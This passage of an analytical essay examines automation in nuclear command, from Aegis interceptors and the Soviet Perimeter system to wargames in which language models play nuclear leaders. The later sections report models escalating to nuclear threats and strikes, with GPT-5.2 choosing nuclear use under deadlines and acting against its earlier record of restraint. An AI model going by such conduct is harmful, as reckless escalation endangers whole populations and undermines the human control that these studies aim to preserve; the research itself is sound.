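Machines play a larger part in an example from Lin's 2025 talk on AI and nuclear weapons. An American warship fires an SM-3, an interceptor that destroys ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. The ship's Aegis system can already run much of the firing sequence automatically, and its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, is adding AI to it. A Chinese early-warning satellite detects the launch, and the Chinese conclude that the Americans are shooting at a satellite.

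In February 2008 the US Navy set a precedent by firing an SM-3 missile from an Aegis ship at a satellite. According to Lin, the Navy changed the software and added instruments but did not modify the missile. An observer who sees only the heat of the launch therefore cannot tell what kind of target the missile was fired at.

In the most dangerous interpretation, the interceptor is heading for the warning satellite itself, to blind China before a nuclear attack. Physics makes this unlikely. If an interceptor finishes its burn at speed $v$ and then coasts straight up, it reaches a height of about

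$$h = \frac{v^2}{2g - v^2/R}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity at the earth's surface and $R$ is the earth's radius. A speed of 4.5 km a second, a common estimate for the newest SM-3, gives about 1,200 km. The most important warning satellites spend much or all of their time far higher, many of them at about 36,000 km, and reaching that height would take more than 10 km a second. Satellites a few hundred kilometres up are within range, though, including many that take pictures. Chinese officers who feared for one of these could wait a few minutes and see whether it was still working.

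The launch would also be easier to explain if someone had just fired a ballistic missile at the ship. In a war with China, that would probably be China, whose commanders would expect an interceptor in reply. Automation adds the most danger in Lin's example when the system fires by mistake when there is no missile, as the Patriot battery near Karbala did in 2003. Chinese officers would then see an interceptor climbing into space with no missile to explain it, and could reasonably guess that it was attacking a satellite.

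Lin observes that no political commitment requires a human in the loop for anti-satellite weapons. Governments have promised human control over their own nuclear decisions. The American promise covers actions critical to informing and executing a decision by the US president. A machine could destroy a satellite that informs the Chinese leadership without breaking that promise, because the attack would affect another government's nuclear decision.

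Such a commitment should be relatively easy to keep for a deliberate attack, because satellites follow predictable orbits and commanders can usually plan a strike on one hours or days ahead. But it would not fix Lin's example, where the ship is trying to hit a missile, not a satellite. A sailor in the loop would have little time and would be thinking about the threat to the ship. The officers who set the ship's patrol area and its rules for automatic fire have more time to consider how a launch would look to Beijing, and could arrange a way to explain one quickly.

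### A firebreak defined by target

The cases of the bombers, the radars and the interceptor suggest placing the human decision according to the target of an attack. The national leadership would have to approve any attack on an opponent's nuclear bases, missile-warning radars, or satellites that carry warnings or nuclear orders. The rule would apply to a pilot, a missile battery, a hacker or an autonomous drone. For attacks on other targets, commanders could still divide work between people and machines according to the time available.

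This avoids the weakness Johnson identified in a boundary based on rank, which is that a junior officer's attack can have strategic effects. It also fits the time margin, because radars and air bases stay in place for years and a request to attack one can usually wait for the head of government. The rule would be harder to apply to mobile missile launchers, which may move before an answer arrives, so following it would mean letting some escape.

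Software could enforce part of the rule. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A targeting platform could withhold protected sites unless the leadership approves, and an autonomous weapon could carry a map of areas it must not attack. These limits would support existing human checks. Klare and Liang expect military staff to vet planned strikes for their effect on an enemy's nuclear forces, but they warn that decision-support software trained on incomplete data could give that concern too little weight. If the weapon is also autonomous, the mistake may go unnoticed.

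The rule would not have stopped the June 2025 raid, because the president had approved it, but it might have changed the radar strikes. Nobody has published who authorised those strikes, or whether that person knew how little the Orsk radar could contribute to the war. Approval is a better safeguard if the leader first hears what the target does for the enemy's nuclear forces and how the enemy might interpret its loss.

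### Shared systems that an attacker cannot recognise

A list of protected targets works only if planners know what belongs on it. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2019 that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could "inadvertently degrade" its nuclear command and create use-or-lose pressure. Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* (2020) notes that this was its first such admission. By then, American planners had presumably studied Chinese missile forces for decades. An autonomous weapon that recognises a command post by its antennas could not tell whether nuclear orders also pass through it.

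The right list also changes. Acton expects warning satellites to become useful against long-range hypersonic gliders, which ground radars mostly cannot detect. If the United States deploys such gliders with conventional warheads, Russian satellites that now warn only of nuclear attacks would also help track conventional ones, giving American commanders a reason to destroy the satellites.

Governments could tell each other which systems their nuclear and conventional forces share, but that would also give an enemy a list of valuable targets. Planners could instead protect everything that might have a nuclear role. Russia would then have an incentive to put more conventional forces beside nuclear ones. A Carnegie Endowment study found that Russia's existing co-location came from economic and administrative convenience, not a plan to deter attack, but a rule that rewarded co-location could change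 that. A broad rule would also protect aircraft used in conventional war. Had Ukraine treated every nuclear-capable aircraft as off limits, Russia could have continued to bomb Ukraine without risking Ukrainian attacks on its bombers.

Requiring approval is less restrictive than a ban in these cases, since leaders can still say yes. But doubtful targets would also need their approval. If there were hundreds, leaders would start approving lists, much as hurried reviewers reportedly did in Gaza.

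### Nuclear targets that states want to threaten

Some governments want to attack nuclear forces because they are nuclear. In *June 1, 2025*, the Security Service of Ukraine boasted that the raid had destroyed part of the "nuclear triad" that the Kremlin had used for intimidation and blackmail. The United States wants to be able to find and destroy an enemy's mobile missiles because its damage-limitation strategy depends on it. A leader with such aims would approve the attack, so the firebreak would record the decision without preventing it.

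Acton traces some of these aims to choices about conventional forces. NATO keeps few troops in the Baltic states and would rely on reinforcements if Russia attacked. To give them time to arrive, the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems that may serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Stationing a larger force there in peacetime would provoke Russia but reduce the need for those strikes. Enthoven made a similar argument in 1963, when he wanted conventional forces strong enough to hold without nuclear weapons. In both cases the most important decision is what conventional forces to maintain, which governments make years before anyone selects a target.

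The states that own these systems have tried to protect them with threats. The 2018 US nuclear policy review raised the possibility of nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems, and Russia's doctrine does much the same. Acton considers the American threat so disproportionate that an enemy might dismiss it as bluster. In 2019 he suggested that milder wording might help more, and that the most promising measures were those a government could take alone, such as making its own officers and officials aware of the risk. Agreements, such as a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, would need better relations and would be hard to define. A government can also adopt an approval rule without trusting or consulting its opponent.

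More autonomy would lengthen the time between approval and attack. Weaver notes that a small drone can lie dormant for days or weeks within 10 km of its target, and that similar hardware could allow the next raid to run without operators. The Ukrainian drones flew the day before Ukrainian and Russian negotiators were due to meet in Istanbul, and Zelenskyy could presumably have called them off until the roofs opened. If the drones had been waiting on a timer with no radio link, he could not have called them off, whatever the negotiators agreed.

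## Automatic retaliation and decisions made in advance

In January 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system meant to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack, even if the attack killed everyone entitled to order it. It was officially named Perimeter, but many writers call it Dead Hand. A leader would make the crucial decision in advance by switching the system on, and machines would take over some of the later steps. That brought it closer than any other known system to letting a machine decide on nuclear war. But one of its developers, Valery Yarynich, defended it as a way to keep leaders from acting in haste.

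### From the switch to the command rockets

Yarynich described the sequence in an interview, and a chapter in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) gives a similar outline.

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. It is normally off.
2. The system checks seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
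3. If it finds them, it tests its communication links with the General Staff. If the links work and no further sign of attack appears for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down, on the assumption that somebody is still alive to order retaliation.
4. If the links are dead, it passes launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
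5. The officers can then launch command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders by radio to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

People act at the beginning and the end, and in between the machine determines whether the officers in the bunker receive authority. Its rules are simple enough that Boulanin's volume compares it to an automated telephone exchange. The United States also had command rockets but never combined them with an automatic trigger because it feared an accident.

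### Disputes about the last step

Accounts differ on whether the officers in the bunker have a choice. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes a system that transfers authority to local commanders and fires the rockets itself. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that the system would trigger missile launches automatically. If so, only the missile crews could still stop a launch, and it might not require them either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, which describes Russia in the late 1990s, explains that the General Staff could launch land-based missiles by remote control, without their crews.

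In interviews in the early 1990s, former Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether a fully automatic system existed. Varfolomey Korobushin, once a deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that Russia had one for use in a crisis. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party adviser on arms, said the system worked but somebody had to activate it, and it was not completely automatic. Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said his colleagues had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said engineers had designed an automatic system but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

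Most of these accounts are compatible if the Soviet Union designed a fully automatic system, rejected it and then built one that kept officers in the bunker. More recent sources support this version. The names add to the confusion, because Boulanin's volume uses "Perimeter" only for the command rockets and "Dead Hand" for the larger system that could use them.

The system's current condition is also uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was operational. The headline of a November 2018 Russian news report, translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, said that Russia had modernised it. In August 2025 President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move after former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand online. Nobody outside Russia has shown what the modernisation involved, or whether the system now uses machine learning.

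Even if the officers do have the final say, they may not use it. Boulanin's volume quotes a description of them as "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system", since they would have drilled the same checklist repeatedly. Petrov could doubt his alarm in 1983 because he had information that his computer lacked. The bunker officers would have lost contact with anyone who could tell them more, and they would be under instructions to treat that silence as evidence of an attack. But they would not face an American president's deadline. If the bunker and the command rockets had survived the first explosions, the officers could probably wait a while for somebody to call.

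### How assured retaliation could buy time

A president who plans to launch on warning has to decide within minutes, before anyone can be certain the attack is real. A Soviet leader with Perimeter could switch it on and wait. He could switch it off again if no explosion followed, and if the attack was real, retaliation would follow whether or not he survived. The time margin would still be only a few minutes, but he would need it for a decision he could reverse, and the irreversible decision would come after the explosions.

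The Soviet government didn't tell the United States about the system, which supports this reading. A system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Secrecy made more sense if the main purpose was to calm Soviet leaders or to ensure retaliation.

How much haste Perimeter prevented depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without it. The Federation of American Scientists describes Soviet command as built to launch on warning, but Podvig finds that the leadership planned to wait for explosions. If Podvig is right, Perimeter made waiting safer for leaders who already meant to wait. In the early 1980s, they feared that an American first strike would destroy the command system and that the missile defences Ronald Reagan had proposed would stop whatever the Soviet Union fired back.

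Some invented figures illustrate how large the benefit could be. Suppose leaders receive a serious false alarm once every ten years and would launch in response to one in 20. They would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every 200 years. Now suppose they instead switch on Perimeter during each alarm and wait. If the sensors wrongly report an explosion in one activation in 1,000, and the links to the General Staff fail in one in 100, both errors would occur together in one activation in 100,000, or once in a million years.

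That result assumes the two errors are unrelated. In a large conventional war, bombs could shake the seismic sensors, cut the links and damage a nuclear power station in the same night. If a single cause produces both errors in one activation out of 100, the mistaken war comes once in 1,000 years. That is one-fifth the rate under launch on warning, but a thousand times the first estimate. RAND lists three main pathways to an inadvertent nuclear conflict: a false indication of attack by Dead Hand, a false alarm in an early-warning system, and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia's borders.

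Activating Perimeter is thus the same kind of human firebreak as switching a Patriot battery to automatic mode. A person judges the situation beforehand, and the machine acts on that judgement later, possibly after the person has died. Perimeter is safer in one respect, because it does nothing until it detects an explosion and loses contact, while a Patriot battery in automatic mode can fire at the first aircraft it misclassifies. But a leader who dies or loses contact after activating Perimeter can't correct a mistake.

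### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own automatic retaliation system. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises their case: hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time to respond that a first strike might cripple American command before anyone ordered retaliation. An enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike first. Lowther and McGiffin therefore proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

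The effect of an automatic retaliation system would depend largely on what triggers it. A system that waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, as Perimeter did, would take some pressure off the president. One that fired when sensors reported incoming missiles would launch on warning without a president's decision, and the test data of November 1979 might have triggered it.

Using AI for the job raises problems that Perimeter's fixed rules did not. Engineers can read a short list of if-then conditions and debate each one, but they can't inspect a trained model in the same way. Because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, the model would also have to learn from simulations, which contain their designers' assumptions. A Soviet computer program called VRYAN assessed the risk of an American first strike, and its operators fed it selective data that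 tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the resulting bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

Any automatic system can malfunction or be sabotaged. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, even though airliners are used far more in real conditions than a nuclear launch system ever could be. An enemy might hack a nuclear launch system to start a war or to prevent retaliation. Disconnecting the system from the internet would help but not be enough, as the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz showed.

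The United States also needs such a system less than the Soviet Union did, because it keeps missile submarines at sea. A summary of ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Nukes and AI* likewise says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. Submarines don't fully resolve Lowther and McGiffin's worry that nobody will be left to send the crews an order. The government could address that by adding command posts and communication links, or by giving certain officers authority in advance, as Eisenhower did. Predelegation has its own dangers, but an officer can still notice that something is wrong.

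### Automation as a threat

Perimeter was meant for defence, but Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz have studied whether a government could use an automatic system to get its way in a crisis. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect, because fear of the consequences would not stop it from launching.

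*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Each used a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people control the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. In this version, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has turned the system on.

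Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they would support crossing it. The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned one version to each of 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

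| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to carry it out | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1 against 38.5 per cent) |
| Less support for crossing Putin's line | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

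In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Automation therefore made the threat more effective but not reliable, since support for crossing the line was still between 42 and 47 per cent.

The MPs' result is the most relevant, because politicians would make the decision, and also the strangest. They thought the automated threat was no more likely to end in nuclear use, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, so they preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Politicians might also have a better excuse for backing down from an unprecedented machine. Nine points in a group of 117 is only about ten people, so a larger sample of politicians might produce a different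 result.

The hardest part of making such a threat is proving that the software has no hidden override, and the experiments also assume that this has been done. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken the threat, though they think even a modest chance that the system is on might frighten the target. A leader could try to convince the target with a demonstration, public statements or private messages. In practice, an enemy's intelligence agencies would rarely be as certain as those in the survey.

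The Soviet Perimeter system waited for an explosion and then for communications to go silent, but the automated system threatened in the survey would fire at the first detection of a NATO missile or aircraft. A false track like the one Patriot crews saw near Karbala in 2003 could start a nuclear war before anyone had looked at it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that states may still be tempted to make such threats. The risk of an accident is part of what makes the threat work, since it gives the target another reason to give in.

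### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz expects governments with the most vulnerable nuclear forces to be the most tempted to automate retaliation. A government that fears losing its weapons in an attack may accept a less reliable response to get a faster one, while a government confident that its weapons would survive gains little from the extra speed. All else being equal, this makes North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, more likely to automate than the United States.

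Russia has a large arsenal, but Horowitz thinks its conventional inferiority to the United States makes it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. He thinks this may be one reason Russia is interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, a torpedo that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber. The general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

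AI could also weaken the confidence this theory depends on. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow stretches of sea might detect submarines. Horowitz doubts that either would soon allow a disarming strike. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once and hit them all before they moved, and underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. But a government only has to believe that its forces are vulnerable to start automating, so an exaggerated account of an enemy's AI could do as much harm as an accurate one.

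A state's willingness to take risks also depends on how well it understands the technology. Horowitz describes a life cycle in three stages:

- **Overconfidence.** People expect more of a new technology than it can do. They adopt it too readily and stop looking for its mistakes, so this is the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability.
- **Distrust.** After disappointments or accidents, people expect too little even though the technology has improved. Union generals in the American Civil War kept their soldiers on muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loading ones were available. In missile warning, officers at this stage might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.
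- **Calibration.** With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

The worst case would be a government that fears for its nuclear forces and has just acquired a system it overrates. A little distrust may be useful. Horowitz suggests that operators who doubt a good warning system are less likely to accept its rare errors. Training can help operators learn sooner how far to trust a system, but AI may be improving too fast for experience to keep up. He cites a 2017 survey in which researchers expected, on average, that an algorithm able to do mathematical research was about 45 years away, but it took less than ten. An officer whose judgement of AI is based on the systems of two years ago could now underestimate what AI can do and still trust it too much in a situation the system has never encountered.

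Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet on how states will use AI in nuclear forces. Perimeter did not use AI, but it broadly supports his theory, since Soviet leaders built it when they feared for their ability to retaliate. Podvig presents evidence that the Soviet military expected some of its missiles to survive, so the weak point was the leadership and its communications. This suggests refining the theory, because a state with well-hidden missiles and a vulnerable capital might be more inclined to automate than the number of weapons it expects to survive would imply.

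The type of government may also affect whether a weak state relies on machines or on predelegation. Autocrats often distrust their own armed forces, and Horowitz points out that an algorithm would reduce the number of people who could disobey an order to launch. A dictator worried about both a first strike and a coup might therefore prefer an automated system to predelegating launch authority to officers.

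### Leaders who want to keep control

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) takes the opposite view of autocrats. It argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, because political leaders trust their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are the least willing to do so. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for making nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have less use for AI for nuclear decisions than in conventional war, since most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance.

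Horowitz partly agrees, noting that leaders usually avoid tying their hands so that they can control how a conflict escalates. That counts against his and Schwartz's finding that tied hands can be an advantage. A leader may well see the advantage and still refuse to let the country's survival depend on a computer, particularly over a place like Estonia, where Russia could choose not to invade.

Perimeter shows the limit of the argument from control. Soviet leaders were as unwilling as any to share power, but they approved a system that could pass the launch decision to a few officers they might never have met. They gave up no control by doing so, because the system would take over only once they were dead or out of contact. A leader's wish to stay in control is a good reason to expect that no machine will overrule him. It offers much less protection against a machine that acts after his death.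 It may even make such a machine attractive, because the machine would extend his decision past the point where his successors could reverse it.

If Danilevich and Surikov were right that the fully automatic design was rejected, its rejection is better evidence for restraint. The generals who considered the design were preparing for the destruction of their own government and still thought an automatic trigger too dangerous. They objected partly for political reasons and partly because they knew how often their sensors failed. A government with much better sensors and a model that had passed every test would find the technical reason less persuasive.

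## What simulated crises show about deadlines, people and machines

No conflict between nuclear-armed states has become a nuclear war, so researchers can't observe how leaders behave in one as time runs out. They use wargames instead, in which players act as officials in an invented crisis and decide what to do as it develops. Some players are now language models.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites a history of American attempts to replace human players in war games with computer models, which made play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use. RAND's 2020 game on machine speed and deterrence had human players, but a single game couldn't separate the effect of speed from everything else in the scenario. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models govern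 eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Most of the five models they tested escalated even when the scenario began without a conflict, and in rare cases a model chose a nuclear attack.

### Human experts and an AI weapon

Lamparth and colleagues ran the same simulated crisis with people and with language models. In the human version, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played advisers on the US National Security Council, at the strategic level. In the scenario, many small Chinese militia vessels confront an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. Each team first recommends a response and sets rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the president has used the weapon, whatever the team advised, and a misfire has caused Chinese casualties. The team then has to deal with China's reaction.

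The researchers varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Neither significantly affected the experts' choices, though China's posture did. The training result is troubling because training mattered so much with Patriot. Advisers who set the rules from a distance may overlook how much a crew's ability to supervise the machine depends on training. But the comparison had only about two dozen teams on each side, so the game could have missed a moderate effect.

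Three OpenAI models played the same game, each writing out a whole team's discussion. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the AI weapon more for targeting.

The simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Models that cannot reproduce disagreement cannot help estimate the value of a dissenting officer like Arkhipov on B-59, although newer models may reproduce it better.

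Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both studies, directs the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative at Stanford University and still runs such games. The Vox journalist Joshua Keating took part in one in autumn 2025 and describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). Political staffers and China specialists played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, advising President Xi Jinping. A naval commander wanted to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of all his ships and fire at threats, and that had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests.

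All the groups required a human order before the hub could fire, however dangerous the crisis became. They had time to discuss this setting around a conference table, but each decision to fire would have to be made in seconds. If a machine must act where people are too slow, the groups should have let the hub fire alone. They refused, but this was a game, and no real sailors would die if they were wrong. The hub then malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway. The malfunction was scripted, so it doesn't show that human approval would fail in practice.

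Keating gives one participant's account, not results. Lamparth and colleagues published results but did not vary how much time the players had. The most direct evidence about deadlines comes from games between machines.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other and themselves. The models acted as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. All three companies have since released newer models.

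On each turn a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which may differ from the announcement. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw the descriptions but not the numbers. The side whose action has the higher number gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game.

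| Share of games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, although models did sometimes reduce the violence. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. After one side took any nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. King's College London's *shall we play a game*, Payne's own summary, gives 25 per cent as the figure for tactical nuclear use, but the paper gives 18 per cent for tactical use and 14 per cent in a separate count.

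In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on Payne's scale, a level he describes as tactical nuclear use. But the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a strike on a military target, so a side that only made the threat counts as having passed 450. The figure may therefore include some games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon.

The percentage also depends on whether one counts games or actions. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that the models cross the nuclear threshold "routinely". A critical post on the discussion site LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, replies that even the most aggressive model chose such options in at most 11 per cent of its actions. Both can be true. The 21 games lasted 329 turns, so an average game contained about 31 actions by the two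 sides. If each action independently had a one in ten chance of reaching 450, the share of games with at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9^{31} \approx 96\%$$

The count by game better indicates the danger of leaving a model in charge throughout a crisis, while the count by action is more informative about a single piece of advice.

### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns if nobody had already won, and the side ahead on territory then won. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

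| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average action, no deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action, deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |
| Games won, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won, deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2's behaviour changed much under a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude's average action hardly changed, and it lost more often under a deadline partly because GPT-5.2 had become a more dangerous opponent. All three all-out nuclear wars happened in games with deadlines. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon, reasoning that it was behind and that there was "no future turn to recover", and won the game.

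Chance is unlikely to explain the change in GPT-5.2. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached the threshold in one of four open-ended games and all eight games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 55 times.

The scenarios are a more serious alternative explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. In one game with a deadline, the side striking first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In another, the leader's regime faced destruction and "all options must be considered". The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's, but argues that each model behaved too consistently across scenarios for the story to explain the change.

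Payne's best evidence is a contest over mining rights, which involved no threat to national survival. GPT-5.2 still reached levels between 450 and 725, compared with a median peak of 175 in open-ended games. He also mentions in passing that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first-strike scenario when the game did not enforce the deadline. A full set of paired games that differed only in the deadline would be more convincing.

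These deadlines were set in turns rather than minutes. GPT-5.2 went through the same stages of reasoning on the last turn as on the first, so it had no less opportunity to think. Only the consequences of waiting changed. A real deadline can do harm by leaving too little time to understand a situation or by removing any later chance to recover from a loss. Payne's games isolate the second effect, which was apparently enough to change one model's choices.

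Use-or-lose pressure on a commander works in the same way, even if he has all night to think. Weapons that could survive the attack would relieve it, but faster warning software would not. The time margin does not measure how strongly a deadline pushes a person towards one answer.

The games also show how a record of restraint can mislead. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns as the deadline approached. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. An armed force that tested an AI adviser only in crises without deadlines could likewise overestimate its restraint.

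### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of whole crises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were newer versions of models in Payne's study, and GPT-5.2 was in both studies. The others were DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios in which the models advised governments. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state chooses whether to avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force or use nuclear force. The rest cover arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme and building nuclear weapons, with 25 scenarios each.

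The researchers put different countries in the same situations and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude never chose it.

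A model's record on escalation did not predict its advice on other questions. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but 69 per cent of its answers on arms control rejected cooperation. The models almost unanimously advised states not to build nuclear weapons. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. This difference need not be bias, because some governments threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

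In some versions, the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. With these sentences, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options 4.2 percentage points more often, a far smaller change than the one between Payne's open-ended and deadline games. This lends some support to his view that frightening language alone did not cause the change in his games. The comparison is loose, however, because a model answering a single question has no losing position to escape from.

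The models' answers often changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent. An officer who asks once could be advised to threaten nuclear war without knowing that the next run would have recommended something milder. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement with little added delay. It would not show whether the advice was good, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

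Jensen and colleagues did not vary time pressure or collect answers from human experts, so their benchmark cannot show whether people would be steadier than the models or less willing to make nuclear threats.

### Where the escalation comes from

Payne wrote a rule into his games that gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of jumping one to three steps up the ladder, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened this way, after it had chosen level 725 in one game and level 950 in the other. The LessWrong post counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and criticises the rule because accidents could only make matters worse. Accidents in real crises can also slow events down, as the blocked stairway on B-59 may have done.

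Payne reports that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war and suggests that its training still restrained it. But he also writes that it "proved willing to reach 1000", which its choices do not support. Excluding the accidents, the only all-out war was the one Gemini chose on turn four of the scenario that rewarded striking first.

Payne also replies to the objection that Cold War details led the models to imitate Cold War behaviour. Each model played both sides, and the three behaved very differently with the same background, so the background did not dictate their choices. The same models might still have escalated more or less in a different setting.

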